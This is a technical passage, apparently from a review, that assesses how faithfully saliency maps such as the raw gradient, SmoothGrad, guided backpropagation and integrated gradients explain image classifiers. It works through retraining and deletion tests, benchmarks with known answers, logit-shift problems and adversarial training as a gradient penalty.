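On intact images the networks reached 84.5% accuracy on Food-101 and 66.7% on Birdsnap, so removing 90% of the pixels in SmoothGrad's order hardly lowered their accuracy. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the raw gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation do no better than a random order, that SmoothGrad is often worse, and that only squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad are clearly better. In their results, however, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only the top 10% of pixels were removed, lowering accuracy on Birdsnap to 58.5%, compared with 60.1% for random removal.

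The columns for kept pixels, however, suggest that SmoothGrad did pick out informative pixels. Networks that saw only its top tenth of pixels reached 83.3% on Food-101, far above the 68.1% for a random tenth. But its bottom tenth, the pixels left after removing the top 90%, was just as informative. The same is nearly true of the raw gradient.

This is probably because ROAR ranked these maps by signed score, which put the most negative gradients in the bottom tenth even though they are important. Squaring a map moves the large negative scores to the top, and Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone made the single-gradient maps slightly better than random. ROAR's result for plain SmoothGrad may therefore be due more to treating negative scores as unimportant than to averaging.

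### Information in the data or use by the model?

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but it replaces the network that the map was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the network may have ignored the pixels, or other pixels may contain the same information.

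They defend retraining with an artificial data set of 16 features. Feature i is

x(i) = a(i)·z/10 + d(i)·η + ε/10

where z determines the label, η and ε are noise, and a(i) is zero for all but four features. They removed the twelve features without any z first, the worst possible order. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, which seems to reward a terrible ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

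However, the original model depends on those twelve features. The noise η affects all 16 features and is much larger than the signal, so a least-squares model generally gives the twelve some weight to subtract η from the other four. Removing them breaks this cancellation, but a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. As ROAR indicates, the twelve features contain no information about the label by themselves, but a faithful map of the original model should still mark them.

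### When the mask reveals the class

In ROAR, the retrained network can also learn from the shape or position of the removed region. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, ROAR covers it with grey, and the new network learns to classify the image from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

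Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with an identity from information theory. The information about the class in the altered image equals

information in the remaining pixel values + information in the mask − information that the mask would still add for someone who has the altered image

A uniform fill makes the mask easy to see, so the last term is close to zero and all the information the mask reveals counts against the map. This leak can be measured by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks with no pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, such a network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on whole images.

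Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the gap by replacing each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. If the side neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

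Rong and colleagues compared eight maps: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad versions of each. They ranked the maps by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. A consistent test should give similar rankings for both orders. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Uniform fill | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
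| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a uniform fill, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings. Interpolation made the rankings fairly consistent and retraining almost irrelevant, so ROAD skips retraining. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one map, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

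The new fill also changed SmoothGrad's ranking. Of the four versions of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked last under retraining with a uniform fill when the most important pixels were removed first. With interpolation, it ranked first in both removal orders, ahead of plain integrated gradients, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. This nearly reverses the ranking Hooker and colleagues reported, though on a different data set. The raw gradient was not among the eight maps tested, so the result doesn't show whether SmoothGrad improves on it.

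### A preference for blobs

A test can be consistent and still favour certain shapes of removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two removal orders that did not depend on the network. One removed scattered random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half the image removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, they reached 62% and 5%.

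Removing a rectangle can hide a whole bird, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves enough of it to recognise. This casts doubt on ROAR's best results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, but left explaining the methods' success to future work. The two methods' Birdsnap results, 12.4% and 9.2%, look impressive compared with removing scattered random pixels but not compared with removing a random rectangle, although the bird photographs come from different collections. A fair baseline would remove random patches as compact as those the map marks.

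Song and colleagues then edited finished maps with either a slight Gaussian blur or a maximum filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Neither edit uses the network or the image. Across three data sets, nine maps and three levels of removal, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the maximum filter improved it in 74. On ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Among unedited maps, smoothness alone explained 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

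Interpolation in ROAD introduces its own bias towards compact masks. Adjacent CIFAR-10 pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolation restores a deleted pixel to nearly its original value when all its neighbours remain. Scattered deletions therefore remove little information, while deleting a large region removes all the detail inside it.

Song and colleagues support their case with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A blurred map therefore can't contain more information about the network than the original. They also construct a case in which an edit improves a map's ROAR score while removing all its information about the model. An image has two random pixels, and the label equals the first. The original map marks the pixel the model relies on, which may be either one. The edited map always marks the first. It gets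 a perfect ROAR score because removing that pixel removes the information about the label, but it is the same for every model.

This proves that a better score doesn't guarantee a more faithful map, but blurring didn't necessarily make the tested maps less faithful. An edit can make information easier to use without adding any. Averaging ten noisy thermometer readings adds no information, but the average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. If the grain in a map hides a correct broad pattern, blurring could similarly improve the ranking of pixels. The random rectangle is better evidence of a fault in the test because it has no correct pattern to reveal.

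### Infidelity, and when smoothing lowers it

Deletion, ROAR and ROAD use only the order of the pixels. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed explanation infidelity to test the scores themselves. For a map φ and a random change I, it is

infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I·φ is the predicted fall in output and the rest is the actual fall. If the test sets one feature of the example to zero at a time, the raw gradient correctly predicts falls of 2, −1 and 0. Its infidelity is zero, even though its ranking did poorly on deletion, because infidelity multiplies each slope by the size of the change before comparing the result with the actual fall.

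The best map depends on the change being tested. Yeh and colleagues show that for tiny changes to single features, the best map approaches the raw gradient. For larger changes it can be something else, so an edited map may improve on the gradient. Their example is a function of two inputs, a and b, whose slope keeps switching between them. At (20, 11.9) its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so b appears not to matter, but raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise of 2. If b increases by only 0.05, the raw gradient correctly predicts no change, while the average wrongly predicts a rise.

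Their theorem gives conditions under which smoothing must help:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C2/(1 − 2√C1) × average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps nearby

- C1 compares two mean squared quantities. The numerator is how much the model's response to the change I differs between x and nearby inputs. The denominator is how badly the maps at those inputs predict the response at x. It is small when the model responds steadily but its maps fluctuate.
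- C2 is the square of the nearby maps' average error divided by the average of their squared errors. If two maps have errors of 2 and −1, C2 is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1. If the errors are 2 and 1, they don't cancel and C2 is 0.9.

Both constants are worst cases over all inputs. If C1 is 0.04, the bound guarantees an improvement when C2 is below 0.6. The paper allows C1 up to about 0.71, but the denominator reaches zero at 0.25, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond that. The bound also compares the smoothed map's infidelity with the average infidelity of maps at nearby inputs, not with that of the raw gradient at x, although Yeh and colleagues say the two are usually very close.

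The best argument that an edit can make a gradient map more faithful is the one for averaging gradients over a neighbourhood of the input x. If the model responds to a meaningful change in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, and the gradients there err in opposite directions, averaging removes the errors and keeps the shared response. If the model's response varies across the neighbourhood, averaging mixes in behaviour that doesn't apply at x.

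The measurements fit this account. The first row of the table uses changes towards a noisy blank image. The other rows replace random squares and multiply each map by the input. The last column is for a map that Yeh and colleagues computed to minimise infidelity.

| Data | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation | Lowest-infidelity map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy blank image | 4.12 | 1.84 | 4.13 | 0.51 |
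| MNIST, squares | 2.38 | 1.89 | 2.38 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, squares | 15.99 | 13.94 | 15.99 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, squares | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

SmoothGrad lowered infidelity in every row, by more than half in the first and hardly at all on ImageNet. Shrinkage can't explain the gains, because Yeh and colleagues rescaled each map to minimize its infidelity before scoring it. This rescaling also limits infidelity to the average squared change in output, since a useless map is scaled to almost zero. On CIFAR-10 the raw gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all scored about 16, so they may have been close to that limit.

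Too much smoothing can make a map less faithful to the model. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing neighbourhood on MNIST, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, while the maps kept getting more stable. An engineer who chooses the noise level by how stable the maps look could easily go past the point where infidelity is lowest.

Lower infidelity also didn't make SmoothGrad maps more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to tell from a map which of the two a network used. SmoothGrad reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people gave about 16 correct answers out of 32 with it and 15 with the raw gradient, no better than guessing. With the lowest-infidelity map, they gave about 28 correct answers.

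## Tests with known answers, and whether the raw gradient is the right standard

In deletion and retraining tests, researchers have no correct map to compare with, so they judge a map by what happens when they damage the image. They can avoid this by building a data set or network in which they already know which pixels matter, and comparing each map with those pixels. But they still have to define "matter", and the definition often determines in advance whether the raw gradient can pass.

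### Why planted data is not enough

The easiest method is to plant features in images and train a network on them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes circles, squares and triangles onto busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct map. This assumes the network uses the whole shape, although one corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle.

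Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show how the assumption can fail. They trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network got both right, even when shown only the edge objects, but it could only guess when shown only the central ones. A faithful map of this network would leave the centre blank, and a comparison with the planted answer would count that as an error.

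They solve this by setting the network's weights by hand as well. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes the same approach, arguing that answers derived from artificial data are trustworthy only when the network is handmade too. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the related criticism that many tests on tables of numbers define the correct answer without reference to the model.

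### Counting pixels with hand-set weights

In one AttributionLab task, the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. The correct map gives every white pixel a score of 1 and every black pixel 0. In another task, the network finds the most common foreground colour. Pixels of that colour count towards the answer, pixels of the other foreground colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

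Zhang and colleagues scale each map to run from −1 to 1 and compare its scores a(i) with the correct scores g(i):

precision = Σ|a(i)·g(i)| / Σ|a(i)|

recall = Σ|a(i)·g(i)| / Σ|g(i)|

Precision falls when a map marks irrelevant pixels, and recall falls when it misses relevant ones. The F1 score combines the two, and a method fails if its F1 score is below 0.5.

On the counting task, guided backpropagation had high recall but lower precision, because it also marked black pixels among the white ones. LRP, DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT) and integrated gradients were almost perfect. On the colour task, guided backpropagation came third of eight methods at finding the pixels that supported the answer. It did not mark the pixels that counted against the answer, as expected from a rule that discards negative signals.

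Zhang and colleagues did not test the raw gradient or SmoothGrad, but a tiny counter shows what would happen. Take the network ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3) at the input (1, 1, 0), with two white pixels and one black:

| Map | Scores | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw gradient | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
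| SmoothGrad, after scaling | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The raw gradient scores lower on precision because it marks the black pixel. But brightening that pixel would raise the count exactly as much as brightening either of the others, so the gradient measures sensitivity correctly. The test instead scores maps on contribution, meaning how much each pixel adds to the count compared with a black one.

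A pixel's contribution depends on the colour it is compared with. In the colour task, the background is (20, 20, 20), which looks almost black. Integrated gradients passed when its path started from this colour and failed when it started from pure black.

The colour task would also be a poor test of the raw gradient. The network recognises a colour value N with a small group of ReLUs whose output is 1 at N and falls to 0 at N − 1 and N + 1. Every matching pixel is exactly at the peak, where the function has a corner and no single slope. Standard software returns a slope of +1 there, although a small increase in the colour value would lower the output. Trained networks almost never receive an input exactly on a corner, so a bad score here would be little evidence of how the raw gradient performs on them.

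### Do deletion tests find the known answer?

Researchers can also use a known answer to check other tests of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of the colour network, one of which responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, such as the black pixels that the deletion test puts in. They ranked eight methods by deletion and by F1 score, and reported a rank correlation between the two of 0.47 for the unpredictable network and 0.61 for the other. With insertion in place of deletion, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.42. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make such tests unreliable.

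The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. The deletion test ranked the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so its correlation with F1 changed only because the F1 ranking did. Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 differently for the two networks, using only supporting pixels for one and all relevant pixels for the other. The insertion ranking also changed, but mainly because DeepSHAP moved from last to first. The published correlations also don't match the published rankings, which give −0.19 and 0.67 for deletion and −0.36 and 0.76 for insertion.

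### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Handmade networks are unlike the ones engineers need to debug. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, instead trained ordinary networks on data with a planted feature and checked that the networks had learned it. In one experiment, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from one age group. They then added the tag to X-rays from other groups and counted how often the network switched its prediction to the tagged group. They treated a network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time, and called it normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every planted feature.

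They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and used SSIM to compare the maps with a correct map that marks only the tag. The last column compares the two networks' maps on images without a tag.

| Data | Map | Match with tag, network relies on it | Match with tag, normal network | Similarity of the networks' maps, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Raw gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
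| Hand X-rays | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knee X-rays | Raw gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knee X-rays | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Raw gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

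Guided backpropagation matched the tag best when the network relied on the tag, but it also produced the most false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms with every method. On the dog photographs, the raw gradient matched the tag better for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag.

An engineer needs a map that differs between the two networks, so the gap between the two "match" columns matters more than either column alone. Guided backpropagation has the largest gap on all three data sets, which is surprising given its results on randomization tests. Learning to detect a tag may change the convolutional filters, which guided maps do depend on. SmoothGrad's gap is larger than the raw gradient's on the hand X-rays and dogs but smaller on the knee X-rays. All these figures need caution, because the correct map is blank except for the tag and SSIM is higher when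 two maps share blank areas.

Some of the false alarms may not be errors. A normal network rarely changes its label when someone adds the tag, but its logits may still respond to the tag's sharp edges. A gradient map that marks those edges would then correctly show what affects the logit, even though it would be misleading as an explanation of the label.

When the planted feature was a blurred background, every map matched it poorly, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35. A map can show where a network responds, but a blur covers a wide area and has no distinct object to mark.

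Adebayo and colleagues also showed 200 people the outputs of normal and faulty dog classifiers and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend each one. For the faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and still 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad, even among people who had been warned about possible planted features. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations in this setting and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some can reveal planted features that people haven't been warned about.

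### Saturation: an important feature with no slope

An output saturates when a feature has already had its full effect, so that changing the feature slightly does nothing. The AttributionLab networks contain a unit that behaves this way:

h(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1))

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 3 the slope is zero, but setting x to 0 would remove the entire output. The raw gradient therefore breaks a rule that Sarpong and Commey call sensitivity, which requires a non-zero score for any feature that changes the prediction.

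| Map at x = 3 | Score of x |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 2 | 0.09 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 |

Thresholding can't help, because it never raises a score of zero. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input back to the sloped section between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients gives the full effect because its path crosses that section.

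The two inner ReLUs send back signals of 1 and −1, which should cancel, but guided backpropagation drops the −1 and so gives the same score. For the same reason, it would give a score of 1 to the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is zero for every x.

Softmax causes a milder kind of saturation. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so the map nearly vanishes. But the gradient shrinks by the same factor for every feature, so the features keep the same ranking.

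### Adding the same function to every logit

Using logits avoids the shrinkage, but the model's predictions don't determine the logits' gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on differences between logits. We can therefore add any function q(x) to all of them without changing any prediction, but this adds the gradient of q to each logit's gradient.

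In the three-feature example, add q(x) = −(2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3) to the logits f and g:

| Gradient at x = (1, 1, 0) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit f | (2, −1, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Logit g | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, −2) |
| Difference f − g | (1, −1, 2) | (1, −1, 2) |
| Probability of the first class | (0.25, −0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.25, 0.5) |

The map for f is now blank, although the classifier's probabilities haven't changed. Smoothing doesn't solve the problem. With σ = 1, the SmoothGrad map for f changes from (2.48, −0.44, 2.28) to (0.48, 0.56, −0.72), so x3 goes from supporting the class to counting against it.

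Deletion tests that record a logit have the same weakness. In the example, the new f is 0 at x and stays 0 whichever features we set to zero, so every map gets an AOPC of 0. But the probability of the first class falls from 0.5 to 0.27 when we set x1 to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy rather than logits.

Although nobody would deliberately add such a function to a real classifier, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the part that all the logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful. They suggest treating e^f(x), suitably scaled, as a measure of how common the image x is among images of the class. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. Those changes don't necessarily distinguish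 the class from others, since the same change can make an image more typical of both huskies and wolves.

They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible. A less drastic solution is to use the difference between two logits, which the added function can't affect and softmax doesn't shrink. This also makes the question more precise. An engineer who wants to know why a classifier labelled a church "restaurant" can take the gradient of the "restaurant" logit minus the "church" logit.

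Srinivas and Fleuret also show that almost identical losses can have very different gradients, because a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can have a steep slope. SmoothGrad protects against this.

### A digit that could have been somewhere else

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more. Their DiffROAR test modifies the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues. It ranks pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, so large negative gradients no longer end up at the bottom, and compares both ends of the ranking:

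DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on only the top k% of pixels − accuracy after retraining on only the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for the task.

For a simple fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the score was positive at every k below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, the score was no better than that of a random ranking. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative at every k below 40%. Three other architectures scored about −5%, 2% and 1% at k = 20%, which is closer to uninformative than to reversed.

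Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests a new network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes this network learns the same features as the old one. The shape of the selected region may also affect the score, as it does in ROAR, so the score could be negative just because the pixels with small gradients are more spread out.

They therefore built BlockMNIST, a data set with a known answer. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same square pattern in every image. Trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Erasing the pattern almost never changed their predictions, but their raw gradients marked both blocks.

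Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always in the top block, and the gradients marked only the digit. They conclude that a gradient map also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. Maps from SmoothGrad at three noise levels, guided backpropagation, LRP and integrated gradients also showed leakage, so editing the gradient didn't remove the problem. In this experiment, maps of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks showed no leakage, except for LRP maps.

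A simplified version explains the leakage. An input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the rest are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that one of the best possible classifiers, in the sense of leaving the widest margin for error, is proportional to

ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

This network adds up the five positions where the signal can appear, so its gradient is equal at all five and zero at the other five, whichever position holds the signal. The networks trained on this data behaved the same way.

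The gradient is correct here, because raising x1 slightly does raise the output even when the signal is in x3. The mistake is reading the map as a list of what decided this prediction. Shah and colleagues accept that marking the other positions seems natural in hindsight, but warn that someone looking at a BlockMNIST map could easily think the square pattern was important. In the simplified version, gradient times input marks only x3, because the other positions contain zeros. Multiplying by the input wouldn't work on BlockMNIST itself, where the pattern has non-zero pixels.

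Shah and colleagues also covered small patches of the image and recorded the effect, and this method leaked too. This suggests that parts of the pattern affect the networks' scores, even though erasing all of it rarely changes the label. As with the hospital tag, whether a pixel matters depends on whether we measure the score or the label.

### In defence of the gradient

For a small enough change to the input, the raw gradient exactly predicts the change in the chosen output, and none of these results shows otherwise. The grain in the map, which some people read as noise and others as signal, is part of that prediction.

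The raw gradient also has no noise level, threshold or cutoff frequency to tune, so nobody can adjust it until it looks right or scores well. Integrated gradients needs a starting image, and AttributionLab shows that a barely visible error in that image can make the method fail a test it would otherwise pass.

The raw gradient depends only on the function a network computes, not on how that function is written. Sarpong and Commey call this implementation invariance. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and both expressions have a gradient of 1. At x = −1, guided backpropagation gives 1 for the plain version and 0 for the version with ReLUs. SmoothGrad is implementation invariant because it averages ordinary gradients.

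The logit-shift argument limits this last advantage. Two classifiers with the same probabilities can have different logits, so their logit gradients can differ. Anyone using the gradient must still choose which output to differentiate, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind depends on such a choice.

### Which claims need the gradient?

| Claim about a prediction | What to check it against |
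|---|---|
| A slight change to this pixel would raise the class score | The raw gradient of that score |
| A slight change to this pixel would favour one class over another | The raw gradient of the difference between the two logits |
| This region adds to the score | The change in score when a stated baseline replaces the region |
| Covering this region would change the label | The label after covering it, with several kinds of fill |
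| The network has learned to rely on a hospital tag | Predictions for the same images with and without the tag |
| Any well-trained network would use this region | Maps and deletion tests from separately trained networks |

A large distance from the raw gradient is evidence against an edited map only for the first two claims, and only if the gradient was computed for the right output. For the other claims, an edited map may do better than the gradient, but showing this requires changing the image or retraining the network.

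## Changing the network instead of the map

All the edits so far start from a trained network whose raw gradient is hard to read. Another option is to train the network so that its raw gradient is readable. The map is then the raw gradient itself, so its distance from the raw gradient is zero.

Researchers found this possibility while defending networks against adversarial attacks. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image slightly to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns from the altered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the gradients of networks trained this way line up with edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks look very noisy. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argued that any highly robust network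 has this property, regardless of how it became robust.

### How an attack becomes a penalty on the gradient

Gong and colleagues explain the effect with a short calculation. Write L for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and δ for the attacker's change to the image. For a small change,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δ(i)·∂L/∂x(i)

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, which is a bound in the maximum norm. The most damaging choice is to move every pixel by the full ε, in the direction of its derivative's sign. Each pixel then adds ε·|∂L/∂x(i)|, so

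largest loss ≈ L(x) + ε·Σ |∂L/∂x(i)|

Training on attacked images therefore approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus an L1 penalty on the gradient. Soft thresholding applies the same type of penalty to a finished map.

In the three-feature example, where f and g are the two classes and f is the correct one, the gradient of the loss at (1, 1, 0) is (−0.5, 0.5, −1). With ε = 0.01, the worst attack moves the input to (0.99, 1.01, −0.01) and raises the loss by about 0.01·(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.02.

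A linear model shows why this penalty favours sparse gradients. Suppose the first of two features carries a signal of size 2, the second a signal of size 1, and the output must be 2. Any weights that satisfy 2·w1 + w2 = 2 produce this output. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights, gives (0.8, 0.4), and an attacker who moves each feature by ε can then shift the output by 1.2ε. The weights (1, 0) limit the shift to ε, so adversarial training favours them. The map becomes sparser because the model no longer uses the second feature.

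In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues proved a related result for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They analysed a method closely related to adversarial training combined with weight decay. As the training set and the hidden layer grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest sum of the gradient's average L1 norm and a measure of complexity. If several classifiers reach the lowest loss, this training therefore selects one whose gradients tend to be sparse.

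The calculation is only a guide for deep networks. Gong and colleagues bound its error by λε²/2, where λ measures how quickly the gradient changes, but this bound assumes that the whole input change has a Euclidean length of at most ε. If each of d colour values can change by up to ε, the bound is d times as large, and d is 150,528 for a standard photograph.

The penalty also acts on the gradient of the loss, which differs slightly from the saliency map. For the usual loss, this gradient equals the gradient of the correct class's probability p, divided by −p. (The paper multiplies by p instead, which makes little difference when p is close to 1.) A network can therefore reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident, which shrinks all the derivatives together without making the map sparser.

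### Blocks and elastic nets

Other limits on the attacker produce other penalties. The last column of the table gives the penalty for the example, with every ε equal to 0.01 and x2 and x3 in one block.

| Limit on the attacker | Penalty on the gradient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No feature moves by more than ε | L1 norm: ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives | 0.020 |
| No block of features moves further than ε in Euclidean distance | Group norm: ε times the sum of the blocks' Euclidean lengths | 0.016 |
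| Each feature moves freely up to ε1, and any excess e costs e²/(4·ε2) | Elastic net: ε1 times the sum of the absolute derivatives plus ε2 times the sum of their squares | 0.035 |

As in group-sparse MoreauGrad, the group norm favours connected patches. The squared term in the elastic net should make the choice of marked pixels more stable.

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette with each penalty. They measured sparsity with the Gini index and ranking quality with DiffROAR, a retraining test from Shah and colleagues. DiffROAR compares the pixels with the largest gradients to those with the smallest, and each score is an average over nine values of k and three training runs. The table includes two of the six elastic-net settings.

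| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| L1 norm, ε = 0.01 | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| L1 norm, ε = 0.05 | 62.04 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| L1 norm, ε = 0.10 | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 50.07 | 2.57 | 86.83 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.50 | 49.15 | 1.32 | 87.57 |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 52.70 | 0.40 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, ε1 = 0.01, ε2 = 0.05 | 57.35 | 3.24 | 87.67 |
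| Elastic net, ε1 = 0.05, ε2 = 0.05 | 61.84 | 2.11 | 84.69 |

The lightest L1 penalty made the maps sparser without reducing accuracy. The strongest reduced accuracy by ten percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the losses as zero or minor. DiffROAR was highest under light penalties and fell as the maps became sparser, and two of the group-norm networks scored below the standard one. So beyond a certain point, a sparser gradient did not rank the useful pixels better. The gains in DiffROAR were also small, at most 1.43 points over standard training.

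If adversarial training worked only through the L1 penalty, adding that penalty directly to the loss should have the same effect. Gong and colleagues tried this, and the maps stayed unstructured. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the penalty. Another possible reason is that a direct penalty controls the slope only at the training images, while adversarial training also uses points a short distance from them.

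They also used artificial images in which they knew which regions distinguished the classes and which showed only the object's location. The L1 penalty raised the map's precision for the distinguishing regions from 16% to 31% and its recall from 44% to 65%. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that the gradients of adversarially trained networks marked the digit rather than the uninformative block.

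### Training the map to match an expert's gaze

Another version of the penalty uses records of where bird experts looked in photographs, and penalises the gradient more heavily where they looked less. The share of the map's top 5% of pixels that matched the experts' rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An unweighted penalty produced no such rise.

Gong and colleagues suggest that such a network makes decisions more like a human. The result supports a weaker claim, because a network can satisfy a gradient penalty either by ignoring the background or by using it through saturated units, which the map would not show. A deletion test on the background could tell the two cases apart.

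### Rounding the corners of the ReLU

The softplus networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues also have a more readable raw gradient. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, approaches the ReLU as β grows. With β = 0.9, softplus networks had no explanation gap, and their expected frequency on ImageNette was 0.202, compared with 0.390 for ReLUs.

Unlike the softened gates of semantic pullbacks, softplus also changes the forward pass. If we put it into the example network without retraining, the map for f changes from (2, −1, 3) to (2.87, −0.42, 2.13), and f rises from 1 to 1.72. The new map is exact for the softplus network, which computes different outputs from the original.

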